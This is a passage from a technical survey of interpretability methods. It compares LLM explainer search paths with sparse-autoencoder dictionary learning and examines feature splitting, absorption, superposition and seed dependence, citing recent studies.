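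A language model can also judge whether two topics belong together without running any tests. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) uses a judge that rates how monosemantic an explanation is from 1 to 5. The judge's instructions allow an explanation to list several terms only if they "describe one unified local property". This is a reasonable way to score wording, but the rating depends on whether the judge recognises what the terms have in common. A judge that doesn't know Corvallis, Rolla and Pullman are university towns might treat them as unrelated. Measuring the feature's activations on Ithaca, a university town missing from the list, and on a town without a university would give better evidence.

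Sometimes a broader explanation covers no text that the two narrower ones don't already cover. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando mention neuron 985 in a small model trained on Python code, which fires on both single-quoted and double-quoted strings. An explainer could easily end up with one well-supported hypothesis for each. But Python has no third kind of quotation mark, so "single or double quotes" and "quotation marks" cover the same cases. No experiment on Python code can separate them, so whether the neuron has one meaning or two depends on how we group concepts. InterpAgent's discovery tool missed this neuron because it looked for differences between prompts with single quotes and prompts with double quotes.

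Absorption can make an inactive text misleading even when the explainer has found the right C. If an explainer tested the "starts with S" latent only on absorbed words such as "short", it would conclude that the latent had a few unrelated triggers when it had one broad meaning with exceptions.

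## Feature splitting, absorption and superposition in a search path

Of the latents that SAGE studied, the one for "can't", from layer 23 of Qwen3-4B, looks most like the result of feature splitting. It stayed at zero on "won't" and "don't", and according to the final description that Han and colleagues print, it activates on the "'t" that follows "can". The search path establishes that this latent is narrow, but not that a general latent for contractions has split into one latent per verb. Feature splitting is a relation between several narrow latents and a broader one in a smaller dictionary, and the path contains the activations of only one latent.

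### Looking for latents that fire on "won't" and "don't"

Several situations would produce the same two zeros. The dictionary might have a separate latent for each contraction, or a general latent for "n't" alongside the narrow one. The target model might also represent "can't" as a separate topic, inability, in which case the dictionary might have no related latents. SAGE's measurements can't distinguish these cases, but recording how the dictionary's other latents activate on the texts SAGE has already written can help.

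This takes little compute because the encoder calculates all its latents from the same activation vector, so one pass over "I won't go" gives every latent's activation on the "'t". Many of the active latents will be unrelated to contractions, and two comparison texts rule out most of those. A latent that also fires on "I will go" is responding to something else in the sentence, and one that fires on "I will not go" may be responding to negation in general. A researcher can then test the remaining latents on all three contractions in new sentences.

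| What the rest of the dictionary contains | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| one latent for "won't", another for "don't", and none for contractions in general | splitting, if a smaller dictionary has a single latent for all three |
| a general latent that fires on all three | a narrow latent alongside an intact general one |
| a general latent that fires on "won't" and "don't" but not on "can't" | absorption, with the "can't" latent taking over one case |
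| no latent specific to the other contractions | no evidence of splitting; the dictionary may simply cover them poorly |

The smaller dictionary should come from the same layer of the same model, and here it should also be a transcoder. Even then, a broad latent in it isn't conclusive evidence, because a small dictionary can merge distinct features that tend to occur together.

A broad latent in the same dictionary also needs checking. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, took latents from 36 dictionaries for Gemma-2-2B and found, for each, the smallest other latent that covered at least 70% of its tokens. They then tested on new tokens whether the narrow latent was a kind of the broader one, as latents for Reuters and CNN are kinds of a latent for news media. When the broader latent fired on under 1% of tokens,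 70% of the pairs passed, but only 3% passed when it fired on over 10%. A latent that fires on a tenth of all tokens will cover "can't" along with many unrelated tokens, so its firing there is weak evidence that it has anything to do with contractions. The encoder directions of narrow and broad latents were also nearly at right angles, so the comparison has to use activations.

Chanin and colleagues' test for splitting needs only one dictionary. They train a simple classifier to recognise a category, such as tokens that start with L, using only the $k$ most useful latents. They score it by F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged tokens that belong to the category) and recall (the share of the category's tokens that it flags). They count a split when adding a latent raises F1 by more than 0.03. F1 jumped when they added a second latent for L, which has separate lowercase and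 uppercase latents, but barely moved for N.

If the three contractions are equally common and each has its own perfect latent, the best single latent has a precision of 1 and a recall of one third, so its F1 is 0.5. F1 rises to 0.8 with two latents and to 1 with three. An intact general latent would reach 1 on its own.

The weakness of this test is that the researcher chooses the category. Three latents for "can't", tax law and dogs would produce the same climb from 0.5 to 1, even though nobody would say they had split from a common feature. The smaller dictionary helps because its groupings come from training rather than from the researcher.

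Chanin and colleagues don't think splitting is necessarily a problem, since the narrower latents are still easy to identify. Splitting matters more if the target model uses the general category. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of a punctuation latent that splits into latents for commas, periods and question marks. If the model's behaviour depends on punctuation in general, none of the three corresponds to what the model uses, even though an explainer could describe each one perfectly.

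### A good description with stubborn exceptions

If the "can't" latent had absorbed part of a general contraction latent, its own search path would look exactly as it does now. The absorption would show up only in a search on the general latent, where a description would pass nearly every test but keep failing on "can't".

Chanin and colleagues' first-letter experiments are the best-studied case of this, partly because a token's spelling determines whether it fits the description. They gave Gemma-2-2B short lists of words with their first letters, then a new word whose first letter the model had to supply. They also trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that finds the direction for "starts with S" in the model's activations. In an SAE with about 16,000 latents at layer 3, latent 6510 matched this direction closely and identified S words with an F1 of 0.81. This latent misses "short",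 although the probe classified that token correctly and the model could spell it.

An explainer working on latent 6510 would see zero activation on "short" and would have to guess the reason. Chanin and colleagues traced it to latent 1085, which fires on "short" instead. Latent 1085's direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe, about a fifth of the main latent's, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it supplied roughly the usual amount of the "starts with S" signal.

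They then tested whether the model relied on that contribution. They measured the model's score for the correct letter minus its average score for the other 25. Switching off latent 1085 on "short" reduced this difference far more than switching off any other latent. When they first removed the part of latent 1085 that lay along the probe direction, switching the latent off no longer had a significant effect, so the spelling information had been in that part.

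The sparsity penalty rewards even partial absorption, as Chanin and colleagues prove for two features at right angles. Let $p_{11}$ be the probability that both features are present and $p_{10}$ the probability that only the general one is. If the specific latent takes over a share $\delta$ of the general direction, the reconstruction stays perfect, and the expected sum of the two activations is

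$$p_{11}(2-\delta) + p_{10},$$

which falls steadily as $\delta$ rises from 0 to 1.

The proof assumes that both features always have the same strength. When Chanin and colleagues let the general feature's strength vary in a small simulation, absorption was only partial. The general latent fired at 1.00 when the general feature was present alone, but at 0.22 when the specific one was present too. When the general feature's strength dropped to 0.75, the latent didn't fire. In a search path, partial absorption would appear as weak activations on some texts containing the word and none on others. SAGE could easily record this as noise or "refine" the hypothesis in response.

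Chanin and colleagues tested hundreds of SAEs and found absorption in all of them, with more in wider and sparser SAEs. Their measure probably underestimates absorption, because it counts a case only if the general latents are completely inactive and one other latent has by far the largest effect. The measure also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, because by then the model has copied the letter to the position where it will answer, so switching off latents on the original word changes little.

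### Other reasons for the same exceptions

Later work on the same task suggests that absorption explains only a minority of missed tokens. In the 36 dictionaries that Zhang and colleagues analysed, absorption accounted for only 19% of the tokens that a letter's main latent missed. Some of the sparsest dictionaries had no proper latent for the letter. In other cases, the target model encoded the first letter weakly. The latent for B, for example, missed many Indonesian verbs with the prefix *ber-*. Another latent had absorbed just one of the 84 such verbs that the probe classified correctly and the B latent missed.

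The description can also be slightly wrong from the start. Zhang and colleagues found a close match between a letter and its main latent in only 5% of cases. More often, the latent covered nearly all of the letter's tokens and many others, typically ones with the letter in second place or a little later. The latent for B, for example, also fired on "getBean" and "listBox". An explainer that tested only words beginning with B would have no reason to change "starts with B" to the better description, "has a B near the start". Random checks on held-out tokens can miss the error too. One rule for the B latent scored 0.93 on a held-out sample but had an F1 of only 0.55 on the whole vocabulary.

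Where absorption did occur, it often looked different from the "short" example. In one dictionary of about 4,000 latents, the main S latent missed 682 S tokens in the test set, and other latents had absorbed 486 of them. One latent, which absorbed 306, responded to "st" anywhere in a token. It fired on "stasis" and "STOR" but also on "estanding" and "RestController", and 44% of the tokens it fired on didn't start with S. Zhang and colleagues counted 7,067 absorbing latents, and in 99.99% of cases, as in this one, neither the absorbing latent nor the general one contained the other.

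An explainer that looked for absorption only among latents for particular S words would therefore miss the largest absorber in that dictionary. Running the exceptions through all the latents would find it immediately. But for most letters, the search would find many small absorbers, usually latents for a word or stem and its translations, such as "home", "hogar" and "hjem". Each typically accounted for about 1% of the missed tokens.

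Another clue, which SAGE doesn't record, is the general latent's pre-activation, the number the encoder computes for it before applying a cut-off. In a Top-K SAE, a latent fires only if its pre-activation is positive and among the $K$ largest on that token. Zhang and colleagues looked at tokens on which a more specific latent fired and the general one didn't. With $K = 20$, the general latent's pre-activation was still positive on 85% to 96% of these tokens, compared with 2% to 12% for a random latent. In ReLU SAEs, a latent that doesn't fire has no positive pre-activation, but the general latent's value still ranked among the top 0.3% to 3% of all latents. An explainer that logged this rank could distinguish an inactive text that nearly fits from an unrelated one.

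Exceptions also depend on the SAE's settings. When Zhang and colleagues used dictionaries that allow more latents to fire at once, the probability that the general latent fired along with the specific one rose from 0.41 to 0.91 and then to 0.99. Chanin and colleagues similarly found that very sparse SAEs tend to learn first-letter latents with high precision and low recall, while less sparse SAEs tend to learn ones with low precision and high recall. The same explainer could thus find a persistent exception in one dictionary and none in another, even with the same target model. An exception in a search path is therefore evidence about the dictionary, and it takes further checks to show that it also reflects the target model.

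Sparsity can also work in the opposite direction and favour the general latent over the specific ones. Zhang (2026), in *HiPACE*, uses the word "absorption" for this case, in which fruit, apple, banana and pear collapse into one shared direction. Suppose that $k$ kinds of fruit are present in one activation vector, and that each consists of the shared direction plus a part of its own with length $\alpha$, at right angles to the others. Suppose also that the penalty is $\lambda$ for each active latent, whatever its strength. Using one latent per fruit costs $\lambda k$ and reconstructs everything. Using only the shared latent costs $\lambda$ plus an error of $\alpha^2 k$, which is less when

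$$\lambda > \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}.$$

With two fruits the threshold is $2\alpha^2$, and with many it approaches $\alpha^2$. With a single fruit, the specific latent always gives a lower loss. Zhang found the predicted ordering in the decoder directions of SAEs for Pythia-160m, a small language model, with partial correlations of −0.68 at layer 6 and −0.93 at layer 11. If trained encoders also follow this rule from one text to the next, "She ate an apple" and a list of fruits could activate different latents. An explainer should therefore vary the number of examples in a text before it concludes that a word lies outside a latent's meaning.

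### How often latents miss texts that resemble their triggers

First letters are an unusual kind of feature, so it helps to know how common such misses are in general. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) measured how reliably a latent fires on new texts similar to those that already activate it. They showed a language model 15 activating texts for each latent, had it write ten more of the same kind, and defined the latent's sensitivity as the share of new texts that activated it. The model never saw a description of the latent, so a bad description can't explain why a new text failed to activate it.

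In a Gemma Scope SAE with a million latents, 1,347 of the tested latents had an interpretability score of at least 0.9. Of these, 82 (6%) fired on no more than half of the new texts, and 23 fired on no more than a fifth. So a latent can fire on texts that are consistent and easy to describe, yet fail to fire on most other texts like them.

The misses don't seem to come from poor test texts. Raters who didn't know each text's source judged 79% of the failed texts indistinguishable from the latent's real activating texts, compared with 83% of texts that did activate the latent.

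Average sensitivity was 0.92 to 0.94 in SAEs with 65,000 latents and 0.85 to 0.87 in those with a million. Tian and colleagues describe absorption as one cause of low sensitivity, and it would produce this kind of decline in wider SAEs. But they didn't check which other latents fired on the failed texts, so other causes could contribute. They also excluded rare latents and any that often failed on shortened versions of their own activating texts. The second filter removed 51% of the latents they examined in the smallest SAEs and 79% in the largest, so the averages apply to a fairly selective group.

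These averages have a direct bearing on failed tests in a search path. If a latent has a sensitivity of 0.93 and an explainer runs six independent positive tests of a perfect description, the chance of at least one failure is

$$1 - 0.93^6 \approx 35\%.$$

At a sensitivity of 0.86 it is about 60%, so one failed test is weak evidence against a description. If the failures are scattered, generally low sensitivity may explain them. If "short" fails in every new sentence while other S words succeed, absorption becomes a better explanation, and a check across the whole dictionary is worth running.

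Some failures come from the test sentence itself. Eight latents in the study had high interpretability scores and a sensitivity of zero. For three of them, Tian and colleagues suspect that the new texts began with the trigger and gave the target model too little context. Across all latents, texts with few words before the trigger failed more often, though most still succeeded. SAGE may be prone to this problem because its review prompt limits suggested test sentences to three to ten words. Repeating a failed test with more words before the trigger would be an easy precaution.

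### Five features in two dimensions

Looking at the whole dictionary can reveal siblings and absorbers, but superposition concerns how the target model arranges its features, and one unit can respond identically with and without it. The pentagon from Elhage and colleagues' toy model shows why. Its five features are directions of length 1 in two dimensions, spaced 72 degrees apart. Suppose they stand for chess, sailing, opera, tax law and gardening, in that order around the circle. A neuron in the next layer takes the input's component along the chess direction and sets negative values to zero. When one feature is present at strength 1, the neuron's response is the cosine of the angle between that feature and chess, or zero if the cosine is negative.

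| | Chess | Sailing | Opera | Tax law | Gardening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angle from chess | 0° | 72° | 144° | 216° | 288° |
| Cosine | 1 | 0.309 | −0.809 | −0.809 | 0.309 |
| Neuron's response | 1 | 0.309 | 0 | 0 | 0.309 |

An explainer would probably describe this neuron as responding strongly to chess and weakly to sailing and gardening. The weak responses are interference that occurs only because five directions have to share two dimensions.

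Now consider a second model with five dimensions, one for each feature, so that no directions overlap. A neuron in its next layer has the five cosines from the table as its weights. If the features are present with strengths $s_1, \ldots, s_5$ and the cosines are $c_1, \ldots, c_5$, both neurons respond with

$$\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{5} s_i c_i\Big).$$

In the first model, the cosines come from the geometry of the features. In the second, they are weights that training could have produced because sailing and gardening were relevant to the neuron's function. The two neurons respond equally to every combination of features. If each text contains the same features at the same strengths in both models, no test text can distinguish the neurons, and their strongest activating texts are the same. An explainer that sees only these texts and activations is therefore as likely to produce a given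 search path in one model as in the other, so the likelihood ratio between superposition and no superposition is exactly 1.

A clean search path doesn't rule out superposition. Elhage and colleagues' toy model stored four features in two dimensions, as two pairs of opposite directions, when each feature was absent 80% of the time. A neuron aligned with one of these directions gets 1 from its own feature, −1 from the opposite one and 0 from the other two. Once negative values are set to zero, the neuron responds only to its own feature. An explainer would find one meaning and no exceptions, even though the model stores twice as many features as it has dimensions.

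### Evidence that would tell the two models apart

The two five-feature models differ in the directions of their features. Elhage and colleagues use the directions as the columns of a matrix $W$ and say that a linear representation is in superposition if $W^\top W$ is not invertible. The entries of $W^\top W$ are the overlaps between pairs of features. In the five-dimensional model, the features are orthogonal unit vectors, so $W^\top W$ is the identity matrix, which is invertible. In the pentagon, the off-diagonal entries are 0.309 and −0.809, and the matrix has rank 2, so it is not invertible. The search on the chess neuron supplies at most one row of $W^\top W$, and rectification has replaced the negative entries in that row with zeros.

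Interference also shows up when someone reads all five directions at once. Suppose sailing and gardening are both present at strength 1 and no other feature is present. The table gives the reading along each feature's direction, before rectification.

| Model | Chess | Sailing | Opera | Tax law | Gardening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two dimensions | 0.618 | 0.191 | −0.500 | −0.500 | 0.191 |
| Five dimensions | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

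In the two-dimensional model, chess has the largest reading even though it is absent from the text. The activation vector is identical to the one for chess alone at strength 0.618, so if strengths can vary freely, no decoder could tell the two situations apart from that vector. The arrangement works only because sailing and gardening rarely occur together. The chess neuron responds to this text at 0.618 in both models, so even here its search path would not help.

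Besides overlap, Shi and colleagues require that a single decoder be able to recover each feature from the activations to within a stated tolerance. Without this condition, any set of overlapping directions would count as superposition, including ones whose information the model had lost. Testing the condition requires known feature values to compare with the decoder's output, and a search on one unit doesn't supply them.

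Searches on many neurons could in principle reveal some of the geometry. In the two-dimensional model, every neuron's unrectified responses to the five features are a combination of the same two patterns, whereas the five-dimensional model allows up to five independent patterns. Detecting this difference would require testing every neuron on the same features and recording its responses before rectification. Current explainers choose different test texts for each unit and record only the final activation, so pooling their logs wouldn't be enough.

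Finding two clear meanings for a neuron does not show whether its features are in superposition. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) considers a neuron that represents both Python code and romance novels, when no other neuron represents either. This is superposition because the two features share one dimension, and the model can use context stored elsewhere to determine which is present. But a search would also find both meanings if the features were only rotated away from the neurons, as in the two-neuron example from Shi and colleagues. Distinguishing the two cases requires measuring the second neuron and checking whether Python and romance can be read separately from the pair.

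## How dictionary learning answers the same questions

A search on the neuron for Python code and romance novels uses one number per token, the neuron's activation. Dictionary learning uses the whole activation vector, so it can give each topic its own latent if the rest of the vector helps distinguish them. The latents it produces depend on settings that researchers choose before training. These are the width (the number of latents), the sparsity (how many latents may fire at once), the random seed (which fixes the starting weights), and the architecture (such as whether a penalty or a hard limit keeps most latents inactive).

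Researchers study these settings by changing one and checking which latents reappear. A latent that disappears under a new seed depended partly on chance, while one that disappears at another width or sparsity depended partly on the researcher's choice of that setting. A latent that survives all these changes is a better candidate for a feature of the target model, though it could still reflect something the dictionaries share, such as their training texts.

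### Missing and composite latents

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, trained eight SAEs on layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, with 768 to 98,304 latents, and moved latents from larger SAEs into smaller ones. If the reconstruction error falls, the new latent supplies information that the smaller SAE lacked. If the error rises, the new latent duplicates information the smaller SAE already had. Testing every combination would take too long, so they classified a latent as novel if its decoder direction had a cosine similarity below 0.7 with every decoder direction in the smaller SAE, which predicts the change in error fairly well.

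Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest SAE, 657 were novel compared with the smallest. One responds to "make sure", and its nearest neighbours in the smaller SAE had a similarity of only about 0.3. The smaller SAE's error was 0.59 higher on inputs where this latent fired than on other inputs, while the larger SAE's was 0.29 higher. Adding all the novel latents to the smaller SAE cut its error by almost 10%. An SAE's lack of a latent for a feature is therefore weak evidence that the target model lacks that feature.

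The other latents overlap with ones in the smaller SAE, and some resemble several at once. Composition explains this, but feature splitting doesn't. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary can cover them with six latents, two of which fire for a blue square. A larger one can have nine latents, one for each combination, so only one fires. The sparsity penalty favours the nine, although they add no information. A search on the "blue square" latent would find that it doesn't fire for blue circles or red squares. The latent combines two features, but these results would make it look like a fragment of a single broader one.

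Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the 49,152 decoder directions of one of their dictionaries to see how common such combinations are. This "meta-SAE" had 2,304 latents and used about four of them to rebuild each direction. It broke a latent for Albert Einstein into parts for science, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. GPT-4o-mini, given only descriptions of a latent's parts, picked the right latent from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

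They conclude that latents often aren't atomic. However, the parts account for only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions. The target model might also treat Einstein as a single concept whose direction lies near those for science and Germany because the concepts are related.

### Broad latents that return

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) give a more optimistic account in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on two embedding models, which each turn a whole text into one vector. About 70% of the directions in the 4,096-latent SAEs had a match in every larger SAE, also at a threshold of 0.7.

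This is compatible with the GPT-2 result because Peng and colleagues count how many of a small dictionary's latents have a match in larger ones, while Leask and colleagues count how many of a larger dictionary's latents are new. The matches are one to one, so even if all 4,096 latents in the small dictionary had a match, the matches would make up only 3% of the largest dictionary.

Peng and colleagues assume that each model has a fixed set of features and prove which ones a dictionary with the right sparsity should recover. If $p_i$ is the share of texts that contain feature $i$, and $T(m)$ is the sum of these shares for all features less common than the $m$-th, a dictionary of width $m$ recovers every feature with

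$$p_i \ge C\,T(m),$$

where $C$ is a constant. Wider dictionaries should thus keep the common features and add rarer ones. The theory also predicts that a broad latent that disappears through splitting should return in a dictionary that is wide enough. The table follows the latent that best matched words starting with "a" in SAEs of three widths. It gives the share of words with each two-letter beginning on which the latent fired.

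| Width | ab- | ah- | ap- | as- |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| 2,048 | 0.24 | 1.00 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| 131,072 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.98 |

In the middle dictionary, narrower latents for "ab", "ap" and "as" had taken over most of these words. An explainer working on the "a" latent there would find many persistent exceptions, nearly all of which would be gone in the widest dictionary. Sparsity seems to matter more than width. The smaller dictionaries allowed 32 active latents per text and the widest allowed 128, and the dip disappeared when Peng and colleagues allowed 128 in the smaller ones too. Anyone who compares dictionaries to diagnose splitting should therefore check that their sparsity is similar, and ideally also try allowing more active latents. The theory still needs a test on the token-by-token activations that explainers usually study.

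### Latents that depend on the seed

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs with 32,768 latents each on a feedforward layer of Pythia-160M, using the same data in the same order and changing only the random seed. The order of latents in a dictionary is arbitrary, so they paired latents across the two SAEs with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average similarity. They did this once for the encoder directions and once for the decoder directions, and counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings with a similarity of at least 0.7.

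Only 42% of the latents were shared, and only 30% for SAEs with 131,072 latents on Llama 3 8B. Even with nine SAEs trained from different seeds, about 35% of the latents in a typical one had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

Some of the unshared latents are easy to interpret. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865 on detection, although the latent paired with it under the other seed had a similarity of only 0.10. Latents that recurred under more seeds had better descriptions on average, but a search path can still end in a precise, well-tested description of a latent that a second training run would not have produced.

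Leask and colleagues found much more agreement, with 94% of latents matching between SAEs of the same size, but they compared only decoder directions and used SAEs with a sparsity penalty. Paulo and Belrose also found more overlap with a penalty than with the hard limit of Top-K SAEs, even at equal sparsity. Overlap fell as dictionaries grew wider or allowed more active latents, and rose with longer training. The share of latents that depend on chance therefore varies with the training recipe.

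Much of the research on explainers uses Gemma Scope. Google DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose that every SAE in that collection started from the same seed, so agreement between two Gemma Scope dictionaries could overstate how stable their latents are.

### Partly random dictionaries

If standard scores reflect how well an SAE has learned the target model's features, an SAE that couldn't learn much should score badly. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B with dictionaries of 73,728 latents. They restricted training in three ways:

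- the frozen decoder keeps its random starting directions;
- the soft-frozen decoder may move, but each direction must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point;
- the frozen encoder keeps its random starting directions, so training can adjust only the firing thresholds and the decoder.

The table gives two of their scores at about 160 active latents per token. The variance figures are for JumpReLU SAEs, which learn a firing threshold for each latent. The editing figures are for BatchTopK SAEs, which limit the number of active latents across a batch of tokens. In the editing test, swapping latents between "Paris" and "Tokyo" should change, for example, the country in the model's output but not the language.

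| | Fully trained | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Causal editing | 0.72 | 0.73 | about 0.6 | 0.63 |

Descriptions of latents from the soft-frozen BatchTopK SAE scored 0.88, compared with 0.90 for the fully trained one. With a frozen encoder, only about 30% of latents scored above 0.7.

The near-ties thus come mostly from the soft-frozen decoder, which is less random than it sounds. A direction that keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its starting point can still reach

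$$\sqrt{1 - 0.8^2} = 0.6$$

with any direction at right angles to that point. In Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so these latents had considerable room to learn. Their encoders had no restriction at all. An exception is single-latent probing, which measures how well one latent identifies a concept such as positive sentiment. There, a fully frozen decoder matched the trained SAE at 0.70 in one comparison.

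The soft-frozen result still matters for search paths, because the encoder alone determines which texts activate a latent. Even a very good search on a soft-frozen latent could provide no evidence about whether the target model uses the latent's decoder direction.

Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on artificial activations with known features. Each activation was a sum of about 20 of 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, and the SAEs had the right width and sparsity. When some features were much more common than others, four architectures all explained about 71% of the variance. Top-K recovered only 43% of the features, and the other three recovered 7% to 9%, almost all of them among the most common. That fits the prediction that common features come first, but it also shows that a dictionary can reconstruct well while missing most of the features.

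### Why a dictionary merges concepts

A latent can have two meanings because the dictionary had no room to separate them. Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026), in *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, analyse this case. Rate is the average number of active latents, and distortion is the reconstruction error. They measure polysemanticity by comparing each of the $m$ latent directions $d_i$ with the true feature directions $v_\ell$:

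$$P = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\Big(1 - \max_\ell \cos^2(d_i, v_\ell)\Big).$$

A latent that points along one feature adds nothing to the sum. One that points halfway between two features at right angles adds 0.5.

Mencattini and colleagues prove that a stricter limit on polysemanticity can never lower the best achievable rate or distortion, and often raises one of them. For example, suppose that salt, pepper and violins each appear in 10% of texts, that salt and pepper appear together in 7%, and that the dictionary has only two latents, which may both fire at once. If each latent stands for one concept, the dictionary leaves out the third and makes errors on 10% of texts. If one latent stands for salt and pepper together and the other for violins, reconstruction improves, because errors occur only when salt or pepper appears alone, in 3% + 3% = 6% of texts.

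In this model, a merged latent beats one for pepper alone whenever pepper occurs more often with salt than without it. This can happen even if the two are uncorrelated, and a correlation doesn't guarantee it. The proof assumes features at right angles and latents that are simple sums of them, so it is little guide to how often real SAEs merge concepts. But it could explain why a latent responds to both salt and pepper even though the target model represents them separately. An explainer that found both meanings would describe the latent correctly but misdescribe how the model represents the two concepts.

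### LLM-based scores as a measure of polysemanticity

Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so researchers use indirect scores instead of $P$. Mencattini and colleagues tested nine of these scores on published SAEs for Gemma. They took pairs in which one SAE was at least as good as the other on both rate and distortion, and better on at least one. They argue that, under the tradeoff, the better SAE should be more polysemantic. They then counted how often each score ranked the better SAE as less polysemantic, which would happen half the time by chance.

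For Top-K SAEs, the score based on language-model descriptions did worst, disagreeing with the prediction in 89% of pairs. The best score, sparse probing, disagreed in 35%.

This result is striking, but the theorem doesn't fully justify the test. The theorem concerns the lowest polysemanticity any SAE could achieve at a given rate and distortion, and trained SAEs may not come close to it. One SAE might have lower rate and distortion than another because it is wider or had more training, and it could easily be less polysemantic too. The 89% may therefore reflect a flaw in the test as much as a flaw in language-model scores.

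### Descriptions of the most active latents

Zhang and Wang argue that if people are to explain a model's behaviour in terms of a dictionary's latents, those latents should form a set of atomic interpretable units. Latents and concepts should match one to one, with no concepts missing and no latents that never fire. Few latents should be active on any one input.

Their main finding concerns latents that account for a large share of the activation. If $z_i(x)$ is the activation of latent $i$ on input $x$, its dominance is

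$$\rho_i(x) = \frac{|z_i(x)|}{\sum_j |z_j(x)|},$$

averaged over inputs. Zhang and Wang sampled over 28,000 latents from more than 600 SAEs. For each, a language model read a description and ranked three texts by how strongly they activated the latent. Guessing would give the right order one time in six. The model got it right 61.8% of the time for the most dominant quarter of latents and 64.1% for the rest.

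The gap is small on average and varies between architectures. It was 5.9 percentage points for BatchTopK and 5.1 for Top-K, while Gated and JumpReLU SAEs showed a slight, non-significant difference in the opposite direction. The average gap persisted when Zhang and Wang changed the explainer and the judge. They also found a similar pattern in artificial data with known concepts, where no language model was involved, so biases in the judge are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

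When studies of explainers sample latents at random, they will mostly miss the frequently firing ones that matter here. The ten latents that fired most often supplied a median of 7.8% of the total activation, but a random sample of ten from a dictionary of 4,000 has only about a 2.5% chance of including any of them.

Dominant latents were also more often redundant, with decoder directions close to those of other latents. Zhang and Wang use the term "feature sharding" for latents that have nearly the same decoder direction but fire in different contexts. In a dictionary for Pythia-160M, one latent fired on "the" and another on possessives such as "whose". The first fired 316 times and the second 57 times, but they fired together only 7 times. Their decoder directions had a similarity of 0.74, and adding either direction to the model's activations usually made the token "aim" more likely.

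A search on either latent would produce a clean, narrow description with no sign of the other latent. Output tests like DAFI's might reveal the connection, because the two latents would have different input hypotheses but similar output hypotheses.

### Training parents and children together

Some newer SAEs learn broad and narrow latents together instead of leaving researchers to match them afterwards. Luo, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *From Atoms to Trees*, train four dictionaries at once, with 2,048 to 16,384 latents, and assign latents in each larger dictionary to parents in the next smaller one. Let $f_p(x)$ be what a parent contributes to the reconstruction, meaning its activation times its decoder direction, and let $f_c(x)$ be the same for a child. An extra term in the loss,

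$$\Big\lVert f_p(x) - \sum_{c} f_c(x) \Big\rVert_2^2,$$

pushes the children's combined contribution towards the parent's. Training also replaces 5% of parents at random with the sum of their children. Every 5,000 steps, each child moves to the parent whose encoder direction is most similar to its own.

One of the resulting trees starts with a latent for time. Its children cover daily and longer timescales, and the daily branch divides into "today" and "tonight", the word "day", and parts of a day such as the morning. On Gemma-2-2B, parents and children fired together more consistently than pairs that Luo and colleagues matched between separately trained SAEs. The largest dictionary also had less absorption than an ordinary SAE (0.922 compared with 0.844, where higher scores mean less absorption) and explained almost the same share of variance.

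However, the tree is partly a product of the method. The procedure leaves out the 20% of latents that least resemble any parent and assigns a parent to each of the rest, whether or not the target model organises those concepts hierarchically.

Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026), in *Tree SAE*, examine a common way to identify parents. A broad latent counts as the parent of a narrow one if it fires on nearly all the tokens on which the narrow one fires. Cao and colleagues call this activation coverage and describe two ways in which it goes wrong:

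- A latent that fires very often can cover many unrelated latents. One fired on 20% of tokens and had no discernible meaning, yet it qualified as the parent of most of the narrower, interpretable latents.
- A parent can fire too weakly for its activation to mean anything. A latent for times such as "today" and "morning" covered one for "Republican" and "Democrat" perfectly, but only through faint activations.

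To exclude such pairs, they add a condition on directions. They train a probe to find the direction $d^*$ that best detects when the child is active, and compare it with the decoder directions of the child and the parent:

$$S = \min(d^* \cdot d_c,\; d^* \cdot d_p).$$

The score is high only if both latents point towards the child's concept. The political latent scored much lower with the time latent than two children that were about time did.

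Their Tree SAE builds both conditions into training. A child can fire only if its parent does, which guarantees coverage. The loss measures how well the broadest level reconstructs the activation alone, then how well the two broadest levels do so together, and so on, which encourages parents to represent the general part of each concept. Cao and colleagues report that Tree SAEs learn far more pairs that meet both conditions than other SAEs do, as expected, since they are trained to. But because the architecture prevents a child from firing without its parent, the fact that they fire together is not evidence of a hierarchy in the target model.

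### Comparing the two methods

| | Search path on one unit | Dictionary learning |
|---|---|---|
| What it observes | one unit's activations on texts that the explainer chose or received | whole activation vectors from a large, fixed set of texts |
| What structure it imposes | the explainer's vocabulary, the number of hypotheses and the stopping rule | width, sparsity and architecture, and sometimes a tree |
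| Where chance enters | the language model's choice of hypotheses and test texts | the seed and the order of the training data |
| Does the unit have several meanings? | yes, if tests on unrelated topics activate it | a wider dictionary may give each meaning its own latent |
| Is it a fragment of a broader feature? | it can show that a latent is narrow or has exceptions | it can supply related latents and broader ones for comparison |
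| Are features in superposition? | one unit's path cannot tell | the directions help, but the number of latents alone proves nothing |

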